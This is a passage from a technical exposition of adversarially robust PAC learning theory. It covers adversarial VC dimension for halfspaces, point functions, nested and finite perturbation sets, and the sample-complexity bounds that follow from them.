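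In this model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length about √d, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). With no attacker, the learner can reach 1 per cent error from a single example by setting w = yx and labelling new inputs by the sign of their inner product with w.

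Suppose the learner averages yx over m examples to get w. For a new example, the inner product of w with yx is typically about d, so the unaltered input is usually on the correct side by a wide margin. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to ρ can lower the inner product by ρ times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. The noise left in w contributes about ρdσ/√m to this reduction. Since σ is of order d^(1/4), keeping the reduction well below d requires m to be of order ρ²√d.

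Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough when ρ is at most 1/4 and not too close to zero, and that almost as many are necessary. If θ is drawn at random and m is below a constant times ρ²√d/log d, every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is hardly better than always giving the same label. For constant ρ, the requirement therefore rises from one example to at least order √d/log d. The proof uses only one fixed alteration per class, so the attacker doesn't have to know the classifier.

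The two results are compatible because the Gaussian model fixes the form of the distribution and leaves only θ unknown, whereas the bound from D must hold for all distributions. For halfspaces, the worst distributions already require a number of examples proportional to d without an attacker, and the attack does not make this worst case worse. The Gaussian model needs far fewer examples without an attacker, and the attack raises its requirement to about √d, which is still below order d.

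Learning under restricted distributions has a separate theory. *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) describes a result by Benedek and Itai that characterises learnability when the distribution is fixed. Montasser and colleagues add that uniform convergence is not necessary for learning in such settings and that ERM is not always optimal, even without an attacker.

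A second model from Schmidt and colleagues shows how much the distribution matters. Each coordinate of an input is ±1 and agrees with the same coordinate of yθ slightly more often than not. Again, one example is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning with linear classifiers needs at least order √d/log d examples once ρ reaches order d^(−1/4). If the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, however, the rounding undoes any attack with ρ < 1, and one example is enough for robust learning too. Adding a rounding step to the network also greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. D depends only on H and U, so it can change when rounding is added to the classifier, but not when only the data distribution changes.

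## Halfspaces: when the dimension stays the same

A halfspace classifier labels x by the sign of w·x − b, where the weight vector w sets the tilt of the boundary and the number b sets its position. In two or more dimensions, the worst alteration of an example depends on w, unlike with thresholds on a line, but the adversarial VC dimension is still no higher than the standard VC dimension. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal prove this in *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries*, the conference version of their 2018 paper, for any attack whose allowed alterations form the same convex, symmetric shape around every input.

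### The theorem

Let B be a nonempty, closed, convex set of vectors in ℝ^d that is symmetric about the origin, meaning that it contains −z whenever it contains z. The attacker may add any vector in B to the input, so U(x) = x + B. Let V be the largest linear subspace inside B. It consists of the directions in which the attacker can move an input without limit. For the class H of all halfspaces,

AVC(H, U) = d + 1 − dim V.

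If B is bounded, V contains only the zero vector, so the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. For any radius r, this covers the usual attacks, such as moving the input by a Euclidean distance of at most r or changing each coordinate by at most r.

### Reducing the attack to one number

To keep the radius visible, write U(x) = x + rB. On an example (x, y), a halfspace is right when y(w·x − b) is positive, and the attacker tries to push this quantity down to zero or below. Adding rz to x changes it by r y(w·z). Since B is symmetric, the largest possible reduction is r‖w‖\*, where

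‖w‖\* = max of w·z over all z in B

is called the dual norm of w. If B is the Euclidean unit ball, ‖w‖\* is the length of w. If B is the cube of vectors with coordinates between −1 and 1, the attacker shifts every coordinate against the sign of its weight, and ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. For w = (3, −4) the dual norm is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the classifier unchanged, so we can scale them to make ‖w‖\* = 1. The robust loss is then 1 exactly when

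y(w·x − b) ≤ r.

The inequality is not strict because Cullina and colleagues count points on the boundary as errors. The left side is the margin, which is the signed distance from x to the boundary in the norm whose unit ball is B. The direction of the worst alteration depends on w, but it lowers the signed distance by r for every example and every halfspace.

Two kinds of weight vector cannot be scaled in this way. If w·v ≠ 0 for some v in V, the dual norm is infinite. The attacker can move any input along v until it crosses the boundary, so the halfspace errs on every example. If B is flat, the dual norm can be zero, for instance when the attacker can change only the first feature and w has zero weight on that feature. The attack then has no effect on the halfspace, and the threshold in the inequality is 0 instead of r.

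### The lower bound

Suppose every example has the label +1. The halfspace errs on x when w·x ≤ b + r. Since b can be any number, so can b + r, and the error patterns on these examples are exactly the patterns that ordinary halfspaces produce. Therefore, when B is bounded, the robust losses also shatter any d + 1 points that H shatters without an attacker, provided the points are all labeled +1.

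The points can be much closer together than the radius of the attack. Suppose the positive examples are (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. The halfspace with w = (1, 1)/√2 and b = −0.965 errs under attack on the first example only. The signed distances are 0.965 for the first example and about 1.036 for the other two, so the attacker can move the first across the boundary but not the others. Moving or tilting the line gives the remaining seven error patterns.

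Examples with opposite labels must be farther apart, because some halfspace has to classify both correctly under attack. To allow for this, Cullina and colleagues start from the origin and d independent vectors, then scale them up until the attack is small compared with the distances between the points. The robust losses then shatter the set whatever its labels.

### The upper bound

Four examples in the plane show why no larger set works. Put them at the corners of a unit square, with the label −1 at (0, 1) and the label +1 at the other three corners, and write f(x) = w·x − b. Because f is linear apart from the constant b,

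f(1, 0) = f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) − f(0, 1).

Suppose a halfspace classifies (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) correctly under attack. Then f(0, 0) and f(1, 1) exceed r, and f(0, 1) is below −r. Since f(1, 0) = f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), f(1, 0) exceeds 3r. The halfspace therefore classifies (1, 0) correctly too, so no halfspace can err on (1, 0) alone.

The opposite pattern, with errors on those three examples and the right answer at (1, 0), is also impossible without an attacker, but it can occur with one. For Euclidean moves of up to 0.4, the weight vector w = (1, −1)/√2 with b = −0.35 gives f(0, 0) = f(1, 1) = 0.35, f(0, 1) ≈ −0.36 and f(1, 0) ≈ 1.06. The first three values are within 0.4 of zero, so the attacker can move those points across the boundary, but (1, 0) is too far away. Because an attack can create new error patterns on a set of points, the proof must use a pattern that remains impossible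 under attack.

For the general proof, take n labelled examples with n > d + 1 − dim V. Consider first the halfspaces whose w is orthogonal to V. These have d − dim V free parameters in w and one more in b, and the list of signed distances

( y₁(w·x₁ − b), …, y_n(w·x_n − b) )

depends linearly on them. All such lists therefore lie in a subspace of ℝⁿ of dimension at most d + 1 − dim V. Since this is less than n, some nonzero vector u is orthogonal to the whole subspace. Replacing u by −u if necessary, we can assume that the entries of u add up to at least 0. At least one entry is then positive.

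No halfspace is right on every example with u_i > 0 and wrong on all the others. To see this, subtract r from each signed distance and call the results v₁, …, v_n, so that v_i is positive exactly when the halfspace is right on example i. The signed distances contribute nothing to u·v because u is orthogonal to them, which leaves

u·v = −r(u₁ + … + u_n) ≤ 0.

But if the halfspace produced this pattern, u_i and v_i would both be positive on the examples it classifies correctly, and neither would be positive on the rest. Then u·v would be greater than 0, which is a contradiction. The same argument with 0 in place of r covers weight vectors of dual norm zero. Halfspaces whose w is not orthogonal to V misclassify every example, so they do not produce the pattern either, since it requires at least one correct classification.

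In the square example, u is −1 at (1, 0) and +1 at the other three corners. These entries sum to 2, so the impossible pattern is the one with an error only at (1, 0).

### A second proof, by convex combinations

In their preprint, Cullina and colleagues also give a proof that covers a more general definition of halfspaces. It resembles the classical argument from Radon's theorem and works whichever label the boundary points receive. We sketch it for bounded B and d + 2 examples.

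As in Radon's theorem, there are numbers c_i, not all zero, with Σc_i = 0 and Σc_i x_i = 0. Let u_i = y_i c_i, flipping the sign of every c_i if necessary so that Σu_i ≥ 0. Suppose some halfspace h is right under attack on the examples with u_i > 0 and wrong on those with u_i < 0. For each example it gets wrong, pick an altered input x_i + z_i that h mislabels.

We now alter the examples that h gets right so that all the alterations, weighted by c_i, sum to zero. We shift x_i by t if c_i > 0 and by −t if c_i < 0, where t = −(Σ_wrong c_i z_i) / (Σ_right |c_i|). Since B is convex and symmetric, and the wrong examples have no more total weight |c_i| than the right ones, t lies in B. The attacker can therefore make these shifts, and h still labels the shifted inputs correctly.

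The weighted sum of all the altered inputs is still zero. Moving the terms with negative c_i to the other side and dividing by their total weight writes one point as two convex combinations. The first uses only altered inputs with c_i > 0. Each of these is either a positive example that h gets right or a negative one that it gets wrong, so h labels all of them +1. By the same reasoning, h labels all the inputs in the second combination −1. Each side of a halfspace is convex, so the point would have to lie on both sides, which is impossible.

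### Features the attacker controls completely

Suppose a spam filter uses ten features, and the sender can change seven of them by at most 0.1 each and the other three by any amount. B is then unbounded in three directions, so V has dimension 3 and the adversarial VC dimension is 10 + 1 − 3 = 8.

Any halfspace that gives weight to one of the three free features errs on every example. The useful halfspaces use only the other seven features and have VC dimension 8, compared with 11 for halfspaces on all ten. In the realizable case with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this reduces the sufficient sample from 14,100 examples to 10,300. But the filter can no longer use three features, so its best robust risk may be much higher.

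If the sender controls all ten features, the dimension falls to 1. Only the two constant classifiers get any example right, and choosing between them takes little data. In the NIPS reviews of *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (2018), one reviewer objected to the definition of learning for this reason, writing that if the best robust risk is high, the theory gives "the right number of samples required to learn this nothing".

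### Which assumptions about the attack matter

The shape B does not have to be convex. Montasser, Goel and colleagues observe in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) that a halfspace labels every point of a set correctly exactly when it does so for the set's convex hull. Replacing each U(x) by its convex hull therefore leaves the robust loss of every halfspace unchanged. So an attacker limited to a finite set of perturbations, the same for every input, is no harder to analyse than one who can also use convex combinations of them.

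For bounded attacks, symmetry is unnecessary too, because b is free. Let p be the largest value of w·z over B, and let q be the largest value of −w·z. A halfspace errs on a positive example when w·x − b ≤ q and on a negative one when −(w·x − b) ≤ p. If we write b′ = b + (q − p)/2, both conditions become

y(w·x − b′) ≤ (p + q)/2.

For each w, the threshold is again the same for all examples, which is all the proof of the upper bound uses. A spammer who can only add suspicious-looking words, raising each feature by up to 0.2, has the same effect on the dimension as one who can move each feature by up to 0.1 in either direction.

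The size of the attack can also differ between inputs. If U(x_i) = x_i + r_iB, we subtract r_i from the i-th signed distance and choose the sign of u so that u₁r₁ + … + u_nr_n is at least 0. The rest of the proof is unchanged. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version, in which each test point belongs to an agent with its own preferences about how the classifier labels it. As long as the attack sizes are bounded, the dimension is still exactly d + 1 − dim V.

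The theorem requires the set of possible alterations to have the same shape around every input, which is not true of many natural attacks. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes different pixels depending on what the image shows. The shape may also vary when a halfspace works on features computed from the raw input, as in a polynomial classifier. Even if the attacker has the same ball of alterations around every raw input, the corresponding sets of features can have different shapes for different inputs.

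### Infinite dimension in the plane

Sundaram and colleagues show that if each input can have its own convex, symmetric perturbation set, the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces can be infinite even in the plane, where the ordinary VC dimension is 3. To shatter n examples, they proceed as follows:

1. List the 2ⁿ possible error patterns, and assign each pattern P its own point s_P on the unit circle, with no two of these points opposite each other.
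2. For each example i, take all the points s_P whose pattern marks i as an error. Let G_i be the convex hull of these points and their opposites.
3. Put all n examples at the origin with the label −1, and let the attacker move example i anywhere in G_i.

For any pattern P, some line separates s_P from all the other chosen points and their opposites, because the points lie on a circle. The halfspace labels the side containing s_P as +1. If P marks example i as an error, s_P belongs to G_i, so the attacker can move the example there and the halfspace errs. If P does not mark it, every corner of G_i lies on the −1 side, so all of G_i does too, and the halfspace is right. The errors are exactly those in P, so the robust losses shatter the n examples.

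Three examples have eight patterns, and we can place their points 22.5 degrees apart, from 0 to 157.5 degrees. Each G_i is then an octagon. The line {z : s_P·z = 0.96} separates s_P from every other corner, because s_P·z is 1 at s_P and at most cos 22.5° ≈ 0.924 at the others.

A perturbation map assigns only one set to each input, so the examples cannot all be at the origin. The gaps on either side of the line leave room to move them apart. If each of the three examples lies within 0.03 of the origin and its octagon shifts with it, the same eight lines still produce all eight patterns. To get infinite dimension from a single map, we repeat the construction for every n around a different centre, such as (10n, 0).

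With a common shape, the threshold in the robust loss may depend on w, but for each w it is the same for all examples. Here each example has its own threshold, which changes in its own way as the line turns. The list of signed distances still lies in a space of dimension 3, but subtracting the thresholds can move it out of that space in many different directions, and no single vector u rules out a pattern for every line.

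The sets G_i can be similar to one another. We can add the same closely spaced points on the circle to every G_i, keeping them distinct from the points s_P. A line can still cut off each s_P alone, so the argument still holds, but every G_i now contains the disc of radius 0.99 and lies inside the disc of radius 1. If every G_i were the same disc, of either radius, the dimension would be 3. A learner can therefore train against the larger disc, where the bound for D = 3 applies. The resulting classifier is at least as robust against the actual attack as against the disc, but it may do worse than the best halfspace for that attack.

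### Input-specific attacks that do less damage

Some attacks that vary from input to input keep the dimension finite. Suppose an attacker in the plane can change each feature by up to 10 per cent of its value. U(x) is then a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and its proportions depend on x. If a_i1 and a_i2 are half the side lengths at x_i, a halfspace errs on example i when

y_i(w·x_i − b) ≤ a_i1|w₁| + a_i2|w₂|.

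Once we fix the signs of w₁ and w₂, both sides of this inequality are linear in the three numbers w₁, w₂ and b. The error patterns for that choice of signs come from a family of VC dimension at most 3. By Sauer's lemma, ten examples have at most 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 such patterns. The four choices of signs together give at most 704 patterns, fewer than the 1,024 needed to shatter ten examples. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore at most 9.

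The dimension can also fall. Flipping a bit adds 1 if the bit is 0 and subtracts 1 if it is 1, so the shape of an attack on n-bit strings also depends on the input. Gourdeau shows that when an attacker can flip up to n − 1 bits, the robust loss class of halfspaces has dimension 2, however large n is. Gourdeau uses the exact-in-the-ball rule, but the original-label rule also gives 2 for n ≥ 2. Under the original-label rule, a classifier is right on an example only if it gives the example's label to every string except possibly the exact opposite of the input. This leaves too few error patterns to shatter three examples.

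### Fitting the data is still easy

In the plane construction with infinite adversarial VC dimension, RERM can fail the same way it does for the point functions, even though the constant classifier −1 has zero robust risk.

In the realizable case, the 2020 paper by Montasser and colleagues gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a halfspace with no robust errors on the sample, for arbitrary convex sets U(x). The algorithm needs a separation oracle, a routine that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating the point from U(x). The weight vectors with no robust errors form a convex set, since the average of two such vectors also has none, so the algorithm can search for one with the ellipsoid method. Given a candidate w, it uses the oracle to look for an altered training input that w mislabels. If it finds one, that input yields a linear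 inequality that every solution satisfies and w violates, and the ellipsoid method uses this inequality to narrow the search.

Sundaram and colleagues show that a learner can also fit separable data efficiently when attacks are given by a different norm at each input, although the dimension is infinite. If the data need not be separable, minimising the number of errors is NP-hard for halfspaces even without an attacker. For labels flipped at random, the 2020 paper gives an efficient learning algorithm that works against attacks bounded in any ℓ_p norm.

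The problem is still learnable despite the infinite dimension. By Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound, a learner that votes over several halfspaces in the plane needs only on the order of (3 + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case, whatever perturbations the attacker can make at each input.

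## How an attack can raise or lower the dimension

For halfspaces, a bounded attack with the same shape at every input leaves the VC dimension unchanged, and the dimension became infinite only with an unusual choice of perturbation sets. For other classes, even one of VC dimension 1, an ordinary attack that moves each input by at most a fixed distance can raise the dimension by any amount. Some other attacks lower the dimension to 1 or 0, even when VC(H) is infinite.

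### Point functions on a grid

Cullina and colleagues demonstrate the rise with point functions on vectors of d integers. As on the line, h_a labels only a as +1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 1.

Without an attacker, the VC dimension is 1. A single vector can get either label, but no classifier gives the label +1 to two different vectors.

With an attacker, h_a errs on a negative example x exactly when the attacker can move x onto a, which requires every coordinate of x to be within 1 of the same coordinate of a. The negative examples on which h_a errs therefore fill a cube of 3^d grid points centred at a, and cubes can pick out many more subsets than single points.

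For d = 2, take the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with the label −1. Four classifiers produce all four error patterns. In the table, the distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any coordinate, so h_a errs when the distance is at most 1.

| a | Distance from (−1, 1) | Distance from (1, −1) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | both examples |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (−1, 1) only |
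| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (1, −1) only |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | neither |

In d dimensions, let the i-th example x_i have −1 in position i and 1 in every other position, again with the label −1. Consider the classifiers h_a where each coordinate of a is 0 or 1. In position i, x_i differs from a by 1 if a_i = 0 and by 2 if a_i = 1. In the other positions they differ by at most 1. So h_a errs on x_i exactly when a_i = 0. (The published proof has the same distances but puts the errors where a_i = 1, a slip that does not change the number of error patterns.) The 2^d choices of a give all 2^d error patterns, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d.

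The dimension is also at most 2d. Every classifier errs on every positive example, so a shattered set contains only negative ones. Given 2d + 1 negative examples, we choose one with the smallest value and one with the largest value in each coordinate, for at most 2d examples in total. Any cube that contains all of these also contains the others, so no classifier errs on all the chosen examples and classifies the rest correctly.

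For d = 100, the ordinary dimension is still 1, but the adversarial dimension is between 100 and 200. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the realizable formula gives about 1,300 examples without an attacker and at least 128,000 with one. Only the bound increases, not the number of examples needed, because a learner can do as well as any point function by labelling everything −1. Cullina and colleagues left open whether an attack can also increase the number of examples needed for learning.

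### Classifiers with private errors

In their 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues give a construction in which the cause of the rise is easier to see. The attack is again an ordinary one, which can move a point in space by a distance of at most γ. Choose m inputs far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap, and give them all the label +1. Then build one classifier for each of the 2^m error patterns:

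1. For each example that the pattern marks as an error, pick a point in its perturbation set, other than the example itself, that no other classifier has used.
2. Label the chosen points −1 and everything else +1.

Each classifier errs under attack on exactly the examples that its pattern marks, so the robust losses shatter all m examples. With m = 2, the examples could be 0 and 10 on a line, with γ = 1. One classifier labels everything +1 and makes no errors. A second labels only 0.5 as −1 and errs on 0. A third labels only 10.5 as −1 and errs on 10. The fourth labels only −0.5 and 9.5 as −1 and errs on both examples.

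The ordinary VC dimension is 1 because at most one classifier labels any given point −1. Shattering two points would require two classifiers that label the first point −1, one that labels the second point −1 and one that labels it +1. The adversarial dimension is exactly m, since a class of 2^m classifiers cannot shatter more than m examples.

We can make the gap infinite by repeating the construction for every m, each time in a separate region of space. At most one classifier still labels any given point −1, so the VC dimension remains 1, but the robust losses now shatter sets of every size. Unlike the plane construction for halfspaces, which used a contrived attack, this one uses an ordinary attack but a contrived class.

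Montasser and colleagues adapt this construction to make every proper learner fail, so an attack can raise the number of examples needed from finite to infinite if the learner has to choose from H. If the learner may output any classifier, Hanneke and Shaeiri showed in 2026 that an attack raises the worst-case number by at most a constant factor.

### Why ordinary shattering misses these errors

Ordinary shattering is defined by the labels that classifiers give to fixed points. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose a different point for each classifier. In both constructions, many classifiers err on the same example, each at a different point in that example's perturbation set.

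Suppose we pick at random one of the 2^m classifiers with private errors. It errs under attack on any given example with probability 1/2. But at most one of the classifiers mislabels any particular altered input, so the random classifier mislabels that input with probability at most 2^(−m), which is less than one in a thousand for m = 10.

An attack can raise the dimension only because the attacker can choose altered inputs based on the classifier. If the attacker had to fix one altered input for each x in advance, the VC dimension of the errors would be at most VC(H).

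In the 2026 paper, Montasser uses this fact to compare two attackers in the realizable case. The first sees the classifier that RERM learned from a random sample before picking an alteration. Against this attacker, the expected robust risk need not fall towards zero as the sample grows. The second must pick a single alteration of the test input to use against all the classifiers that RERM might learn from different samples of size n. On average over test examples, even the best such alteration fools only a small share of these classifiers, of order VC(H)/n up to logarithmic factors. This helps a majority vote because the attacker has to fool half the voters with the same altered input. In the class with private errors, a vote of all the classifiers labels every point +1 when m is at least 2, so it makes no errors on the m examples.

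The points that cause the errors can also be very rare within each perturbation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* constructs a class of 2^m classifiers whose worst-case robust losses shatter m examples. If the loss instead ignores errors on a sufficiently small part of the perturbation set, its VC dimension can fall to 1, because each classifier's errors fit inside that part. However, this is a weaker form of robustness, since an attacker searches for damaging perturbations and may find one however rare it is.

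Although these points may be rare, each perturbation set must contain many of them. When the robust losses shatter m examples, each example is an error in half of the 2^m patterns. If no altered input fools more than one classifier, each perturbation set must contain at least 2^(m−1) different points. An attacker with only a few options per input therefore cannot raise the dimension of these classes by much.

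### Nested perturbation sets

If an attack's perturbation sets are nested, meaning that for any two inputs one of the two sets contains the other, then AVC(H, U) ≤ 1 for every class of classifiers H.

To prove this, take any two examples (x, y) and (x′, y′), named so that U(x) lies inside U(x′).

- If the labels are equal, any classifier that errs on x also errs on x′, because the attacker can use the same altered input in both cases. No classifier gets x wrong and x′ right.
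- If the labels are opposite, a classifier that is right on both would have to give both labels to every point of U(x). This is impossible because U(x) is not empty.

Either way, at least one of the four error patterns never occurs, so no pair of examples is shattered. This holds for every H.

For example, suppose a spam filter scores each message by its share of suspicious words, and the attacker can replace any number of those words with harmless ones. A score of x can then become any score from 0 to x, so U(x) = [0, x]. Because these intervals are nested, any class of filters based on this score, however complicated, has adversarial VC dimension at most 1.

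The dimension is low, but the attack also limits how accurate any classifier can be. No classifier can be robustly correct on two examples with opposite labels, so all the examples on which it is robustly correct have the same label. Its robust risk is therefore at least the share of the rarer label. If 40 per cent of messages are spam, every filter based on this score has robust risk at least 0.4, and the trivial filter that lets everything through achieves 0.4. The learner needs few examples because it can do no better than predict the more common label for every message.

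The robust losses can shatter large sets even when the perturbation sets share a point. This happens in the plane construction for halfspaces, where the perturbation sets around each centre can share a large disc. A shared point does prevent a classifier from being right on examples of both labels, because the classifier gives that point only one label. But the proof for nested sets also requires the errors on examples with equal labels to be ordered, and a shared point does not guarantee this.

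Sundaram and colleagues prove a related bound for test points that have their own preferences about how the classifier labels them. The strategic VC dimension they define is at most 2 for every class when the cost of altering an input is separable, meaning that it depends only on how far a score for the new input exceeds a score for the old one. The sets of inputs that different test points can reach within the same budget are therefore nested.

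### An attacker with no limits

The simplest nested attack lets the attacker replace any input with any other, so U(x) is the whole input space for every x. Let H be the class of all functions from an infinite input space to {+1, −1}. Its ordinary VC dimension is infinite because it contains every labelling of every finite set. Under this attack, its adversarial VC dimension is 1, because the nested-sets bound limits it to at most 1 and the two constant classifiers shatter any single example, one labelling it correctly and the other incorrectly.

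The infinite class becomes simple under attack because its classifiers have only three distinct corrupted versions. If h is constant, so is its corrupted version. If h takes both values, the attacker can always find an input that h mislabels, so the corrupted version outputs ⊥ everywhere. Only the two corrupted versions that come from constant classifiers are ever right.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, use this case to show that robust learning does not require a finite VC dimension. In the realizable setting, all examples must have the same label, so the learner needs only one example to choose the correct constant classifier. In the agnostic setting, the learner must determine which label is more common, and this takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples when the two are nearly equally common. The adversarial dimension of 1 gives a bound of this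 order, whereas any bound in terms of VC(H) is infinite. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound is the best possible among those that hold for all perturbation maps, but they note that a particular class and attack can require far fewer examples.

In the 2022 paper, Montasser and colleagues also give a less extreme example, in which halfspaces use infinitely many features and the attacker fully controls all but d of them. The learner can ignore the features the attacker controls, so it needs only on the order of d examples for a fixed accuracy.

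The adversarial VC dimension can be smaller than the ordinary one, which at first confused a reviewer of the NIPS paper by Cullina and colleagues. An attack can make learning easier because the learner only has to match the best robust risk in H, which changes with the attack. When an attack makes many classifiers fail on the same examples, the learner no longer has to choose between them. It then needs fewer examples to find the best classifier, even though that classifier may perform much worse than it would without an attacker.

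### More power for the attacker, lower dimension

The same class can show both effects as the attacker gets stronger. The point functions are an example when d is at least 2 and each input coordinate must be −1, 0 or 1. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to r, as long as the result is still an allowed input.

- For r = 0, there is no attack, and the dimension is 1.
- For r = 1, the dimension is at least d, because the grid contains all the examples and classifiers from the earlier proof.
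- For r = 2, the attacker can reach every input from every other. Every point function takes both values on the grid, so every classifier errs on every example. Only one error pattern ever occurs, and the dimension is 0.

By contrast, the lowest robust risk in the class never falls as r grows. Suppose d = 10 and all 3^10 = 59,049 inputs are equally likely and labeled −1.

| Attack radius r | Adversarial VC dimension | Lowest robust risk |
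|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | between 10 and 15 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Without an attack, each classifier errs on a single input. For r = 1, the best choice of a is a corner of the grid, where h_a errs on 2^10 = 1,024 inputs. The dimension is at most 15 because the class has fewer than 2^16 members. For r = 2, every classifier has robust risk 1, so the learner needs no data.

The dimension at one attack radius therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the dimension at another, so each radius needs its own analysis. Halfspaces on all of ℝ^d are an exception because their dimension is d + 1 at every finite radius.

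Even halfspaces lose this stability when the input space is bounded. Suppose an image has d pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to ρ without leaving that range. For ρ below 1/2, the dimension is still at least d + 1, because we can place d + 1 positive examples so close to the uniform grey image that the limits on pixel values do not restrict the attacker. At ρ = 1/2, the attacker can turn every image into the uniform grey one, so no classifier has a robust risk below the share of the rarer label. At ρ = 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, and the dimension is 1.

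## Bounding the dimension when each input has finitely many perturbations

The classes with private errors need perturbation sets of exponential size, and a similar limit holds for every class. Let d = VC(H), and suppose that each perturbation set U(x) has at most k members. Then the adversarial VC dimension is at most of order d log k, whatever those members are. Norm-bounded attacks usually allow infinitely many perturbations, but a finite set of points can often replace them. We write n for the number of coordinates of an input.

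### The counting bound

The perturbation sets of m labelled examples contain at most mk points altogether. The labels that h gives to those points settle which of the m examples it gets wrong under attack. H therefore cannot produce more error patterns on the examples than it produces labellings of the points, and Sauer's lemma limits the labellings to (emk/d)^d when mk ≥ d. If the robust losses shatter the m examples, all 2^m patterns occur, so

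2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d, or equivalently m/d ≤ log₂(ek) + log₂(m/d).

The left side of the second inequality grows faster in m than the right side, so the inequality fails once m is large enough. Since log₂ t ≤ t/2 for t ≥ 4, it implies for k ≥ 2 that

AVC(H, U) ≤ 2d log₂(ek).

If m/d is below 4, the bound holds anyway, because its right side is then more than 4d.

Solving the inequality numerically gives a tighter bound than the closed form. For d = 10 and k = 100, the closed form gives 161, but the inequality holds at m = 116 and fails at m = 117, so the dimension is at most 116. Using the exact sum in Sauer's lemma lowers this bound to 112. In the realizable case with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, increasing the dimension from 10 to 116 raises the sufficient sample size from about 12,800 examples to 149,000.

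The logarithm matters most when the attacker makes several independent choices. If a message has 20 words and a spammer can replace each one with any of four synonyms, k is 5^20, or about 95 trillion, but the dimension is still below 54d.

The argument doesn't use the shape of the perturbation sets, so its bound can be far from the true value. With halfspaces and the same finite list of shifts at every input, for example, the dimension is n + 1 for every k.

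### From k log k to log k

In 2018, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour gave a sample bound that grows like k log k. A year later, Montasser and colleagues reduced this to log k · (log log k)³ in the agnostic case, using an improper learner. The counting bound removes the (log log k)³ factor and applies to plain RERM, which needs on the order of (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples for k ≥ 2.

The journal version of the 2018 paper does not advertise this rate. In its abstract, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a sample size of order

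(kd log^(3/2+α)(kd) + log(1/δ))/ε² for any α > 0,

which is still slightly worse than linear in k. Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, a doctoral thesis that includes the journal paper, repeats the linear rate. Yet Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, credit a lemma in the same journal paper with the bound d log k on the dimension of the robust loss class.

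The two rates probably differ because they concern different losses. The learner in the journal paper plays a mixture of classifiers. Its loss on an example is the mixture's average error at the worst of the k corruptions, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so Sauer's lemma does not apply directly. For a single classifier, the robust loss is 0 or 1, and the count above applies. The lemma as quoted in 2025 also omits the constant factor. Taken literally, it would give dimension 0 for k = 1, where the true value can be d.

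### Why the logarithm can be necessary

If we keep only the points that cause errors in the perturbation sets of the construction with private errors, each set has k = 2^(m−1) points. The adversarial dimension is then m = 1 + log₂ k, while the ordinary dimension is still 1. For k = 512, the adversarial dimension is 10, and the counting bound for d = 1 gives at most 12.

For larger d, we place d copies of the construction in separate regions and let H contain every way of choosing one classifier per region. Both dimensions add across the regions, so VC(H) = d and AVC(H, U) = d(1 + log₂ k). With d = 10 and at most 100 options per input, we can fit seven examples in each region, using 64 options for each example, and reach dimension 70. The largest possible dimension for these values of d and k is therefore between 70 and 112.

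Montasser and colleagues point out that the number of examples must also sometimes grow by a factor of log k if the learner is proper. Learners that take votes avoid this factor.

### When a few points represent an infinite set exactly

Let H be the halfspaces in the plane, and let the attacker change an input's two coordinates by a combined total of at most 1. U(x) is then a diamond, and a halfspace labels the whole diamond correctly exactly when it labels the four corners correctly. The attack therefore has the same robust losses as one with k = 4, so the bound on the dimension for k = 4 applies even though U(x) is infinite. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, use this example to show how someone who can only query a classifier might measure its robustness. They call a set like the four corners a witness set.

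In n dimensions the diamond has 2n corners, so the counting bound is of order n log n. A cube has 2^n corners, which raises the bound to order n². The true dimension is n + 1 in both cases.

A finite set of points can only approximate a disc, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of them. A polygon with on the order of 1/√γ corners fits between the disc of radius 1 and the disc of radius 1 + γ. For γ = 0.1, an octagon is enough. A halfspace that is correct on the larger disc is correct at the eight corners, which in turn makes it correct on the whole smaller disc. So RERM can train against the eight corners and return a halfspace that is nearly as robust at radius 1 as the best halfspace is at radius 1.1.

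### Grids and tolerance

For other classes, a classifier that is right at the corners, or at every point of a fine grid, may still be wrong at points in between. For example, a classifier with private errors can fail at a single point that the grid misses. One workaround is to relax the goal and adjust the classifier that RERM returns.

The relaxed goal is tolerant learning, which Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner had introduced in earlier work. The learner's robust risk at radius r must be at most ε above the lowest robust risk in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. In the realizable version, some classifier in H has zero robust risk at the larger radius. The 2025 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues meets this goal as follows:

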